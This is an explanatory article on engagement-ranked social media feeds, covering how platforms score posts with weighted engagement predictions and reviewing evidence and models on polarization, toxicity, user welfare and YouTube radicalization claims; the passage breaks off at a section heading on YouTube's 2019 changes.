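# Engagement-optimizing recommender systems and the dispute over their harms

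## How engagement-ranked feeds work and what would count as a failure

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user of an online service, usually by predicting what that user will do with each one. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X fill their main feeds this way. They mostly predict engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments, reshares and return visits, and place items higher when they expect more of it. The older chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, without any prediction. Facebook and Instagram still offer one, a few taps away from the default.

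For roughly a decade, critics have blamed engagement ranking for political polarization, radicalization and mental illness among adolescents, and for contributing to mass violence in Myanmar. Some studies of these effects have found harm, and others have found very little. In *Better Feeds*, an expert report for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) say the evidence on polarization in the aggregate is mixed, but they see enough in the rest of the research to recommend different designs. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what would count as a failure, which is hard to settle without knowing how a feed works.

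### From candidate posts to a ranked screen

When a user opens an app, the software has a fraction of a second to choose from a very large pool of posts. It removes posts that break the platform's rules, then runs a quick, rough search for candidates, both among accounts the user follows and among strangers whose posts resemble what the user responded to earlier. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced X's 2025 code backwards from the finished timeline to its inputs and found that this search gathers about 1,700 posts. On Instagram, a lightweight model keeps about 700 posts from followed accounts and the system then scores about 500, according to Meta's public description, *Instagram Feed AI system* (updated June 2026).

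To score the candidates, a heavier model first estimates how likely the user is to like, comment on, share, linger on, or hide each one, or take any other action on a list the company has drawn up. It bases these estimates on patterns in past logs, which record who posted, in what format, how the user responded to earlier posts by the same person, and how other people reacted.

The software then has to turn a list of probabilities into one number. In the simplest design the company gives each behaviour a weight and adds up the products:

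score = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + … + wₙ × pₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one behaviour, and each w is its weight. The weighted sum is the ranking objective, and the feed shows posts in order of their scores. Other platforms assign values to past behaviours and train a neural network to predict the total directly, as Moehring and colleagues explain. This design puts the same value judgements in the training labels, where they are harder to find. Platforms then make a few corrections, for instance to stop one author from filling the screen. The default settings in the X code that Bekavac and Mayer read multiply a post's score by 0.75 if the user does not follow the account and by 0.75 again if the post is a reply, so a reply from an account the user does not follow keeps 0.5625 of its original score.

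As the user scrolls, the software logs the response to every post on the screen. Engineers retrain the model on these logs, so past reactions shape later predictions. The logs contain no responses to posts that the system never showed. They also mix up a post's appeal with the effect of its position, since people look at whatever is on top. That is presumably why Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* lists a post's position in the feed among the inputs for predicting whether a user will scroll past. Creators also learn to make more of what the system promotes.

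The last step is testing changes to the whole system. Engineers constantly propose changes, such as a new model, a new weight or a new source of candidates, and choose among them by A/B test. They randomly assign some users to the new version, leave others on the old one, and compare the two groups after days or weeks. If the chosen metrics rise, the company releases the change to everyone. A feed is therefore optimized at two levels, since the model fits its predictions to behaviour and the company keeps whichever version of the whole system raises its metrics.

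Executives choose the metrics, product teams propose the weights, and policy staff write the rules on forbidden content, but no human reviews the individual ranking decisions. If a billion people opened a feed five times a day and each opening required 500 scores, the system would compute 2.5 trillion scores daily. Staff see averages across groups in a test, and perhaps a sample of complaints.

### An invented example

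Suppose the model has made the following predictions for one user and two posts.

| | Like | Comment | Reshare | Score with weights 1, 1, 1 | Score with weights 1, 10, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Post B | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 1.00 |

With equal weights, post A ranks first. If the company counts a comment or a reshare as worth ten likes, post B scores twice as high as post A, even though the posts, the user and the predictions are the same. If comments and reshares have the same weight, any weight above about 1.7 puts post B first.

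Neither score measures whether the user is glad to have seen a post. Post B might be a friend's good news or an insult that people cannot leave unanswered. A comment counts the same in both cases unless the company builds a separate model to tell them apart. The company could also add a term for satisfaction. Suppose the model predicts from surveys a 60 percent chance that the user would call post A worth the time, and a 30 percent chance for post B. Adding this term to the second set of weights returns post A to the top only if the term's own weight exceeds about 1.7. At a weight of 1, the order would stay the same even though the score now includes what users said they value.

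Weights of this size are realistic. Bekavac and Mayer cite an earlier reading of Twitter's 2023 documentation, according to which a reply counted as much as 27 likes, or 150 likes if the post's author then engaged with that reply. Facebook made a broadly similar change in 2018.

### What the platforms disclose in 2026

X has published the most about its formula. It released new code on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, and Elon Musk promised a new release every four weeks. In the version of May 2026, X (2026) lists fifteen predicted actions. Eleven are signs of interest, such as a like, a reply, a click on the author's profile or dwelling on the post, and the other four are "not interested", block, mute and report. The score is the weighted sum given above, with negative weights on actions such as blocking. X also says it has removed every hand-engineered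 feature and most of its rules of thumb, which leaves fewer places where a person has decided what counts as relevant. Instead, it says, a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) infers relevance from each user's history of engagement.

The sizes of the weights remain undisclosed. In the 2025 release, which still used a different ranking model, Bekavac and Mayer found 30 ranking weights, all with a default value of zero. X sets the working values elsewhere and can vary them between experimental groups. Outsiders can therefore see which behaviours X predicts, but not which it rewards or how strongly.

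Meta publishes plain-language cards about its ranking systems instead of code. The Facebook card from June 2026 describes how the system narrows the selection to about 500 posts, gives each a relevance score, and makes predictions that range from whether a user will scroll past a post to whether they will click a link and stay on the outside site. *Facebook Reels AI system*, the card for short videos, covers predictions of how long a user will watch a reel, whether they will finish it, whether they will keep watching reels after opening one, and how likely they are to hide it or ask for less of the same. One Instagram prediction is labeled "How likely you are to enjoy this post", and its listed inputs include likes, comments, reshares and time spent. Another estimates whether the first post in the feed will keep the user there for the rest of the session. None of these cards gives the weights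 assigned to the predictions.

YouTube says it aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximize their long-term satisfaction. It lists satisfaction surveys among its main signals, along with watch history, searches, likes, dislikes and "not interested" clicks, but doesn't say how much weight the surveys carry. TikTok describes its prediction score as an estimate of how likely the user is to interact with a video. Moehring and colleagues, relying on press reporting, say TikTok's two key metrics are retention and time spent.

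All of this comes from the companies themselves. It is good evidence about the kind of system they run but poor evidence about its priorities, because they leave out the numbers that set them. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain their main ranking parameters in plain language and the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't use profiling. It does not list source code among the things companies must give researchers.

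### Delegated optimization of a proxy

In delegated optimization, people hand a choice to an automated system that optimizes for a measurable target, with little human review of individual decisions. An engagement-ranked feed fits this definition closely, since the system chooses what each person sees next. Its target is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the company or the user wants. For example, logged time spent can serve as a proxy for "time well spent", which can't be logged directly.

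Companies had ordinary reasons to choose this proxy. Advertising pays for most of these services, and users who spend more time on a platform see more advertisements and generate more data for targeting them, which Moehring and colleagues describe as a self-reinforcing cycle. Companies also reward product teams for short-term gains in usage. And every swipe produces engagement data at almost no cost, whereas surveys cover only a small fraction of users and posts.

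Competition also discourages firms from giving up gains in watch time, because a firm that did so on its own would risk losing users' time, and advertisers, to a rival. Engadget's *Facebook is using AI to supercharge the algorithm that recommends you videos* reports that Meta made competing with TikTok a top priority and that a new recommendation engine raised watch time on Reels by roughly 8 to 10 percent in tests. In July 2025, Meta said the time Americans spent on Facebook video had grown by more than 20 percent in a year, according to ETCentric's *Meta Updates Recommendation Algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025).

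A useful proxy can still diverge from what it is meant to measure. YouTube learned this early, when ranking by clicks favoured sensational titles and thumbnails, as an employee recalls in Social Media Today's *YouTube provides new overview of how its video recommendation systems work*. The company then switched to watch time. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2018 that posts close to violating the platform's rules draw more engagement on average, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". He called the pattern natural, but Moehring and colleagues, who quote the note, object that ranking helps create it because creators learn which posts are rewarded.

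The clearest recent measurement comes from Meta, which asked Facebook users at random moments how well the video they had just watched matched their interests. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that Meta's older rules for inferring interest had a precision of 48.3 percent, meaning that users agreed with fewer than half of the matches those rules identified. A small model trained on the survey answers raised precision to 63.2 percent, and Meta now uses its output to modestly boost or demote videos in ranking. In an A/B test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ones fell by 6.84 percent, and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent.

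These results confirm that behaviour is only a rough guide to what people say they want, and they come from a company with no reason to exaggerate the gap between the two. But engagement and satisfaction rose together, which does not fit the claim that a platform can serve its users only by losing their attention. This may partly reflect a selection effect, because Meta judged the change partly by user retention and would have been less likely to adopt one that pleased users but reduced retention. The survey also measured only interest in a single video, straight after viewing, and not how people felt about an evening of videos.

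Stated preference, meaning what users say they want when asked, is the usual yardstick for judging engagement as a proxy. Moehring and colleagues borrow a comparison from Jon Kleinberg and his co-authors, in which a party guest keeps eating potato chips and the host keeps refilling the bowl, although the guest would like to eat better. The comparison is persuasive for someone scrolling at two in the morning but weaker as a general rule. Survey respondents report what they would like to be true of themselves, they differ from people who don't respond, and some of the pleasures they wouldn't defend in a survey are still real. A gap between clicks and survey answers is therefore a reason to look for harm, but it doesn't show that harm has occurred.

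A gap is also different from drift, which means that the gap between what the ranking objective rewards and what serves users is growing. Drift could plausibly occur as models are retrained on past responses, creators adapt, and A/B tests steadily select changes. Demonstrating it requires measuring the gap at two dates with the same instrument, which outsiders have rarely been able to do. The gap can also shrink. Meta was already using survey-based predictions alongside behavioural ones in 2023, according to its *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023), and the Reels change suggests that a company can narrow the gap when it wants to.

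### Failure events and diffuse failures

A feed can harm its users while working as designed. Its predictions may be accurate, its metrics may be rising, and its engineers may have good reason to think the launch went well. Failure is therefore harder to define for a feed than for a bridge.

In one invented case, a company triples the weight on reshares in half of its markets. Within a week, reports of graphic violence double there and stay flat elsewhere. The company reverses the change, and the reports fall back. In a second invented case, a feed shortens the average teenager's sleep by six minutes a night for ten years. The total harm in the second case is probably far larger, but no parent, doctor or engineer notices it.

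The first case is a failure event, meaning a harm with a date, a place and a cause that outsiders can agree on. The sleep loss is a diffuse failure, spread so thinly over people and years that no single case proves it. European regulators use a related idea, systemic risk, and Moehring and colleagues list what such harms tend to share: large scale, feedback between the recommender and other actors, damage to rights or institutions, and difficulty of reversal. Diffuse failure is a narrower idea that concerns only whether anyone can see the harm and trace it, so a diffuse harm might be quite easy to reverse once somebody found it.

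Four tests apply to every case that follows.

- **A date.** Did the harm begin, or clearly worsen, at a time that one can match to a change in the feed?
- **A measurable harm.** Is there a count or a score that does not depend on the platform's own description, such as deaths, diagnoses or answers to a standard questionnaire?
- **A counterfactual.** What would have happened under a different ranking? This is where most disputes turn out to lie, because the alternative may be a chronological feed, the same feed with other weights, or no platform at all, and each comparison can give a different answer. A chronological feed is no neutral baseline either; it rewards frequent posting and can carry more untrustworthy material.
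- **An agreed cause.** Would informed people without a stake in the outcome, or even with opposed stakes, accept that ranking contributed, as distinct from the people who posted, the messaging features or events outside the platform?

A harm that passes all four tests is a failure event. A harm that does not may still be real, since a diffuse failure will almost by definition miss the first test and usually the fourth. The absence of a visible disaster is therefore weak evidence that a feed is harmless. But if every null result is taken as a sign that the damage is subtle, a claim of diffuse failure can never be disproved. Anyone making such a claim should predict an average difference, in a stated group and under a stated comparison, that a large enough study could contradict.

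### The kinds of evidence and their weaknesses

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run automated accounts that imitate users and record what the platform recommends to them. This lets outsiders control the inputs. *When 'For You' Isn't for You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used test accounts to check whether TikTok users can get rid of a topic. It found that the "Not Interested" button works best among the available signals, but that many feeds fill up with the unwanted topic again once the account stops pressing it. This is solid evidence about how the software behaves, but it doesn't show how many real people behave like the test accounts or how the videos affect viewers.

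In browsing panels, volunteers install software that records what they visit, so researchers can observe real habits over months. But volunteers differ from everyone else, phone apps are harder to record than websites, and researchers cannot tell from a log of what people watched which items the system recommended and which people sought out.

Randomized experiments deal with that last problem by assigning people to different feeds at random, so that any later difference between the groups comes from the feed or from chance, which statistics can bound. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed 144 articles, describes the limits of these experiments. The standard analysis assumes that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome, but on a social network it does, because users in the control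 group still read, answer and argue with users in the treatment group. An experiment on some users also barely changes the supply of posts, whereas a change for everyone would alter what politicians, publishers and influencers find worth posting. A small effect in a three-month experiment therefore does not rule out a larger effect of the system as a whole, but it is not evidence for one.

The other difficulty is that outside researchers seldom see the results of the controlled tests that platforms routinely run to raise engagement. Moehring and colleagues propose requiring holdout experiments, in which a company exempts a group of users from design changes for at least 12 months and publishes the aggregate results. These experiments would capture slow effects that short tests miss, but not effects on society as a whole.

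Natural experiments compare groups that were separated by accident or by an outside decision, such as towns that got a service at different times. They can cover whole communities and long periods. But the groups may also have differed in other ways, and the comparison is usually between having the platform and not having it, so the result does not isolate the effect of the ranking.

Internal documents show what staff measured, feared and proposed, often based on data that nobody outside the company has. They are most useful for showing what a company knew. They need more care as evidence of effects, because someone selected them for release and because staff concern about a survey's results doesn't make the survey stronger evidence.

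Court findings draw on sworn testimony and compelled disclosure. But a jury decides whether a company is liable to particular plaintiffs under a particular law. In civil cases, the standard is typically the balance of probabilities, which is looser than the one scientists apply to a general causal claim. A feed could also injure one vulnerable person without affecting the average user, so a verdict for one plaintiff doesn't establish general harm. Settlements usually end a dispute without a finding.

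### Reading effect sizes

Studies of feeds measure outcomes on different scales, such as a 100-point rating of warmth towards a political party, a depression questionnaire, or a news quiz. To compare results, researchers divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. If ratings of a party have an SD of 25 points and a new feed lowers the average by 5 points, the effect is 0.2 SD.

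For one person, 0.03 SD is very small, three quarters of a point on that same scale. If scores follow a bell curve, it moves someone from the 50th percentile to about the 51st, while 0.2 SD would move them to about the 58th.

Detecting an effect this small takes a very large sample. With about 400 people in each of two groups, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 SD at the conventional 5 percent threshold. To have the same chance of detecting 0.03 SD, it needs about 17,400 in each group. Few university teams can recruit that many people, but a platform can do it in an afternoon. A finding of "no significant effect" in a study of a few hundred users therefore rules out large harms but not small ones, so the range of values compatible with the data deserves as much attention as the estimate itself.

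Whether an effect of 0.03 SD matters depends on how many people it reaches. If 10 percent of teenagers score above the treatment threshold on a symptom scale, and a feed raises everyone's score by 0.03 SD, the share above the threshold rises to about 10.5 percent. Among 10 million teenagers, that is more than 50,000 additional people. This calculation assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that everyone's score shifts equally, but real effects may be large for a few people and absent for the rest. Many of the studies report only the average effect, which can be the same in both cases.

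## Twitter's ranking compared with what its users said they wanted

Meta's survey of Reels viewers found a gap between what people watch and what they say interests them, but Meta designed the survey and decided which results to publish. Outside researchers measured a similar gap on Twitter in February 2023, five months before it became X. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared users' ranked feeds with the chronological feeds they would have seen at the same moment, and asked them about every tweet in both. Twitter's April 2023 code predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying, watching an embedded video and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

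### The same users, two feeds

The researchers used an online crowd-working site to recruit 806 American adults who said they used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. They could take part up to four times over about two weeks. Each time, a Chrome extension covered the page while it copied the first ten tweets of the user's ranked feed, and the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The user then read the roughly twenty tweets in random order. For each tweet, the user reported what emotions the author expressed, what emotions they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. They also said whether the tweet was political and, if so, whether it attacked the author's opponents.

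Because one person judged both feeds in one sitting, the differences can't come from comparing different kinds of people or different news days. On the Knight First Amendment Institute's site, Milli and colleagues give these shares for political tweets:

| Share of political tweets | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing anger | 52% | 62% |
| Hostile to the author's political opponents | 38% | 46% |
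| From the user's own political side | 48% | 50% |
| From the opposing side | 11% | 16% |

Twitter's ranked feed contained angrier posts but also more posts from users' opponents. This fits the common complaint that feeds enrage people, but not the equally familiar one that feeds isolate people from their opponents.

Across all tweets, political or not, those in the ranked feed expressed 0.47 SD more anger, and readers felt 0.27 SD angrier. Readers also felt 0.12 SD happier, so the ranking seems to have favoured emotion in general, especially anger. After reading political tweets from the ranked feed, users felt 0.17 SD worse about the opposing side and 0.08 SD better about their own. Users reported these reactions right after reading each tweet, and Milli and colleagues leave open whether they last.

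Users said they wanted the tweets in the ranked feed slightly more than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 SD. But they wanted the ranked feed's political tweets less than the chronological feed's, by 0.18 SD. The charge that Twitter showed people things they didn't want therefore holds for political tweets but not for the feed as a whole. The overall gain in satisfaction was still small, even though Twitter's own experiments found that ranking had a large effect on how much time people spent on the platform.

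The sample was younger and more Democratic than the Twitter users in a national election survey (56 percent of the sample were Democrats, compared with 43 percent in the survey). Answering questions about twenty tweets in a row is also tiring, and readers may misjudge the mood of a tweet's author. To check for such misjudgments, the researchers had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets separately, and the results pointed the same way.

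### Re-ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, −1 if the user did not, and 0 if the user was indifferent, and kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. This feed had more happiness and less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the ranked feed.

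Almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility, however, came from showing fewer tweets by the user's political opponents. Hostility towards the user's own party fell, while hostility towards the opponents stayed roughly the same, so users apparently didn't much mind insults to the other side. Giving users what they ask for could therefore make a feed both more pleasant and more one-sided. The researchers found no significant difference between this feed and the ranked one in how readers felt about either party.

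When the researchers made a small change to the ranking, breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility to opponents, hostile content fell sharply and like-minded content did not rise. But they could choose only from about twenty tweets per user, half of which Twitter's engagement ranking had picked. A platform could choose from a far larger pool, which might include civil posts from the other side that users would welcome. The researchers also describe the whole re-ranking exercise as exploratory, so the design is best treated as promising but not yet tested.

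### A gap, but not yet a drift

The audit measured the gap in a single month, so it cannot show whether the gap changed over time. It could also understate the effect of ranking, since the chronological feed may include tweets written to suit the ranking and tweets from accounts that users found through it.

The closest thing to a second measurement uses data from September and October 2024. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the personal values of 715 American users of X, such as caring, tradition or conformity to rules, with the values expressed in posts, as labelled by a language model trained on human judgements. Users tended to follow accounts whose posts expressed values like their own (a correlation of 0.30), but their values correlated negatively (−0.15) with those that made a post more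 likely to reach the ranked feed. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but Democrats' replies went slightly more often to posts that conflicted with theirs, presumably because they were arguing. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of engagement, but Twitter's formula weighted them far more heavily than likes. Users who often replied to argue would then be shown more posts they disagreed with. This explanation fits well with how weighted ranking works, but the evidence on personal behaviour comes from 961 actions by 149 people, and the researchers say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

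The two studies used different questions, so they cannot show whether the gap widened between 2023 and 2024. The Twitter case has a good counterfactual and a measure that doesn't depend on the company, but it has no date, because nobody can name the week in which the gap opened. Ranking clearly caused the difference between the two feeds, but informed people can still disagree about whether an angrier selection of political tweets, rated 0.18 SD lower, is a diffuse harm or no harm at all.

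### How more engagement can mean less welfare

Economists often treat what people choose as the best evidence of what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) work out what happens when a platform relies on this assumption but its users each have conflicting preferences of their own. They assume that the platform's only aim is to make users happy and that it can observe only their behaviour.

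Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the reflective self's gains count as the user's welfare. An item is worth *v* to the reflective self on average, and the time it takes would be worth *W* if spent elsewhere. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability *q*. But each item also has a probability *p* of hooking the impulsive self, which moves on to the next item before the reflective self can object. Once the reflective self has had enough, the session drags on until an item fails to hook the impulsive one. On average, this gives

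items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the part of the session that the reflective self wants, and the second covers the overrun. The reflective self knows about the overrun and decides whether to open the app, so the user stays away if expected welfare is negative.

In this example, W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.9. The reflective self then wants ten items on average and gains 0.5 from each, for a total of 5. The third column below shows the effect of making content more "moreish", the authors' word for a high p, while changing nothing else. In the last column, moreish content is also more enjoyable, so v rises by 0.4 times p.

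| p | Items per visit | Welfare, v fixed at 1.5 | Welfare, v = 1.5 + 0.4p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 19 if the user came | −4, user stays away | −0.4, user stays away |

With v fixed, raising p from 0 to 0.8 lengthens the visit by 40 percent, to 14 items, and removes four fifths of its value. The visit would also last 14 items if the platform had instead improved its content until the user's reflective self wanted that many (p at 0, q at about 0.93), but welfare would then be 7. The platform cannot tell the two cases apart from session length alone. If it keeps raising p, engagement climbs until the user abruptly quits, which resembles a heavy user suddenly announcing that they are deleting their account.

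The last column shows that not every hook is harmful. Welfare rises with engagement until p reaches 0.5, after which the two no longer rise together. In Kleinberg and colleagues' party example, the host can safely keep refilling a bowl of salad, provided the host can tell which bowl holds the salad.

The model proves that engagement and welfare can diverge, but not that they have on any real platform, since nobody outside a platform can observe p. It also assumes that the reflective self is right.

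### What toxic posts do to engagement

Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, warns that ranking can surface content of this kind, which he calls the "car crash we can't look away from", Social Media Today reports. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with similar content. Volunteers installed a browser extension that hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group for six weeks. A co-author's account in ProMarket, *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), puts the number of volunteers at 742 and describes toxic content as rude, disrespectful or hostile. In a 2023 draft, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues classed as toxic 6.6 percent of the content users saw.

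People who saw less toxicity spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements. Their own writing also became less toxic. A separate survey experiment suggested that hostile posts arouse curiosity, and that people may engage with content that does not benefit them.

Because the researchers assigned the extension at random, this is good evidence that toxic content causes engagement, and it explains how a ranking system can come to favour hostility even when hostility is not part of its objective. A company that hides such posts loses advertising revenue, though the loss may depend on the platform and on what replaces them. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five rankings that promoted constructive or informative content, with 9,386 users over up to six months. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit,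 but rose by 0.32 minutes on X.

### When leaving alone costs more than staying

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, W, the value of a user's time away from the platform, is a fixed number. On a real social platform it depends on what everyone else does, because an evening away from Instagram is worth less when all one's friends are there. Suppose a student would want $40 to quit on her own, since she would miss the plans her friends make, but would pay $10 for everyone, herself included, to quit together. Products are usually valued by how much a user would have to be paid to give them up while others keep using them. That method puts her benefit at $40, even though she would be better off if the product did not exist.

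Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for this pattern among college students, in experiments where the answers could have real financial consequences. By the usual measure, TikTok and Instagram both made the students better off. When the researchers included the harm each platform does to people who don't use it, the estimated benefit of both turned negative, meaning that students would on balance pay for everyone, themselves included, to leave. In the working paper, they report that large shares of active users would prefer each platform not to exist.

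Ranking is only one possible reason for this. The experiments compared having a platform with not having it, and a chronological Instagram could leave non-users out just as much. College students are also probably more exposed to such pressure than most adults. The result matters here mainly because it weakens the common inference that people who use an app every day must be glad to have it.

### The case for the ranked feed

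Considerable evidence still supports that inference. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects evidence from leaked and published documents and from a workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms and several research institutions. Several platforms had kept some users on a chronological feed for months or years as an experiment. These users spent much less time on the service and were less likely to keep coming back, and the difference didn't fade. On Twitter, they saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day, but the rate of "marginally abusive" posts was about 8 percent higher, possibly because Twitter's ranking included quality measures as well as engagement.

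Few users switch the ranking off when they can. A 2022 estimate put the share of Twitter users who do so between one and ten percent. This is limited evidence that the rest prefer the ranking, because most people never change their settings. When Meta let users hide like counts, 0.72 percent did so, but when it hid the counts by default, 35 percent left them hidden.

Surveys have problems too. Platform staff at the workshop said that "Does this post make you angry?" and "Would this post make people angry?" often get significantly different answers, and that on five-point scales it's hard to get anything but a 4 or a 5. Companies can also choose questions strategically. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Milli and colleagues asked whether users wanted to see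 tweets like the one shown, which is a relatively neutral question.

Companies can also reply that they don't maximize raw engagement. In *Ranking by Engagement* (2023), the economist Tom Cunningham argues that executives care most about long-run retention, usually measured as the number of people who use the service each day, and would give up substantial engagement to raise it. Prioritizing retention ought to help users. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so return visits contain information about welfare that session length lacks.

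That information is limited. In the worked example, with v fixed, visits are longest when p is five sixths. The user then sees 15 items and gains nothing, but has no reason to leave. A platform loses users if it makes them worse off than they would be elsewhere, but it can keep them without making them any better off. If other people's presence on the platform has also made being elsewhere less valuable, as in Bursztyn and colleagues' account, people may return to a platform they wish would disappear.

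### How far the corrections go

Running an experiment for longer can reverse its result. Facebook removed some of its quality measures, mainly those against clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements, for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active, viewing about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years it was less active than other users. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time fell by 0.5 percent over three weeks, then recovered and overtook the comparison group's within three months. Cunningham and colleagues say that companies typically decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks of testing, which would have led to the wrong decision in both cases.

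Satisfaction surveys have also become common, and five of the seven platforms at the workshop used survey answers about individual posts in their ranking. The models that predict answers for other users and posts are imprecise. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the predictions account for roughly 4 percent of the variation. Such weak predictions can still be useful across billions of posts. When Facebook ranked political posts partly by predicted answers to a "worth your time" question, views of misinformation fell by 12 percent in a 15-day test. In another Facebook test, a model of what users would dislike cut viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10 percent and raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3 percent.

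Changes to ranking have smaller effects on answers to broader questions. They often change how many people report a particular bad experience, but they seldom change overall satisfaction enough for a company to detect. Their effects on well-being or polarization are typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Cunningham and colleagues warn that these results don't prove that feeds have no effect on well-being or polarization.

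Whether companies will put much more weight on surveys depends largely on how doing so affects user retention. Several companies told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, though some of their other surveys did not. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence either way. Some companies also found that the same model worked differently on posts about cats and posts about politics. Companies would probably need to collect extra survey answers about political posts, the part of the feed where Twitter's users liked the ranking least.

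## YouTube and the charge of radicalization

Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking favoured angrier political posts. Critics of YouTube made the more serious charge that its recommendations turned ordinary viewers into extremists. They mostly described the site as it worked between 2012, when YouTube began to rank by watch time, and 2019, when it began recommending conspiracy theories and similar videos less often. Nearly all the careful studies date from after that change.

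### From clicks to watch time

In a 2012 post called "Why We Focus on Watch Time", YouTube explained its switch from clicks to watch time, the number of minutes people spend on a video.

In a hypothetical example, YouTube shows each of three videos to 100 people. Ten click on a celebrity video with a misleading title and leave after a minute. Four click on a cooking lesson and stay for ten minutes, and one clicks on a lecture about a secret world government and stays for an hour. Ranking by clicks puts the celebrity video first and the lecture last. Ranking by watch time reverses the order, because viewers spent 60 minutes in total on the lecture, 40 on the cooking lesson and 10 on the celebrity video.

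Ranking by watch time therefore penalizes misleading thumbnails but favours videos that hold a small audience for a long time. A personalized system can also look for other people who resemble that audience. Ranking this way does not favour extremism as such, since an hour-long chess lecture would do equally well with the right viewer. The charge of radicalization depends on the further assumption that extreme videos hold attention better than others.

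YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, said in 2019 that "it is not the case that extreme content drives a higher version of engagement", that watch time was not the only metric, and that recommendations covered a spectrum of opinion. Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, were sceptical, partly because Mark Zuckerberg had said that extreme content does raise engagement. But Zuckerberg was speaking about Facebook, and YouTube had not disclosed how much weight it gave its other metrics, so outsiders could not determine whether Mohan was right.

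YouTube attributes 70 percent of its watch time to recommendations, as Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) note in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*. That share presumably includes autoplayed videos and new uploads from channels the viewer already followed. The figure measures how much viewing comes through the recommender, but not how much would disappear without it.

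### The rabbit-hole charge

In March 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the *New York Times* that YouTube "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". She reported that YouTube recommended white supremacist rants after videos of Donald Trump's rallies, left-wing conspiracy theories after Hillary Clinton videos, and videos about ultramarathons after videos about jogging. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported a similar pattern a month earlier. In June 2019 the *New York Times* published Kevin Roose's "The Making of a YouTube Radical", about Caleb Cain, a young man who said that YouTube had drawn him into the far right, a path that people began to call a rabbit hole.

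The testable claim is that recommendations lead people to watch more extreme videos than they would otherwise have chosen. For that to be true, YouTube has to recommend such videos, and people who would not have found them anyway have to watch them. Radicalization in the ordinary sense also requires that the videos change what people believe or are willing to do. Cain's testimony is evidence that someone can watch a great deal of YouTube and become an extremist, but nobody can say what he would have watched if YouTube had ranked videos differently.

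Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) distinguish filter bubbles from rabbit holes in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. In a filter bubble, the system keeps offering a person more of what they already agree with, as when a conservative sees mostly conservative videos. A rabbit hole also requires the videos to become more extreme as the person keeps watching. The distinction matters because several studies find filter bubbles on YouTube but little sign of rabbit holes.

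### The 2019 cut in "borderline" recommendations

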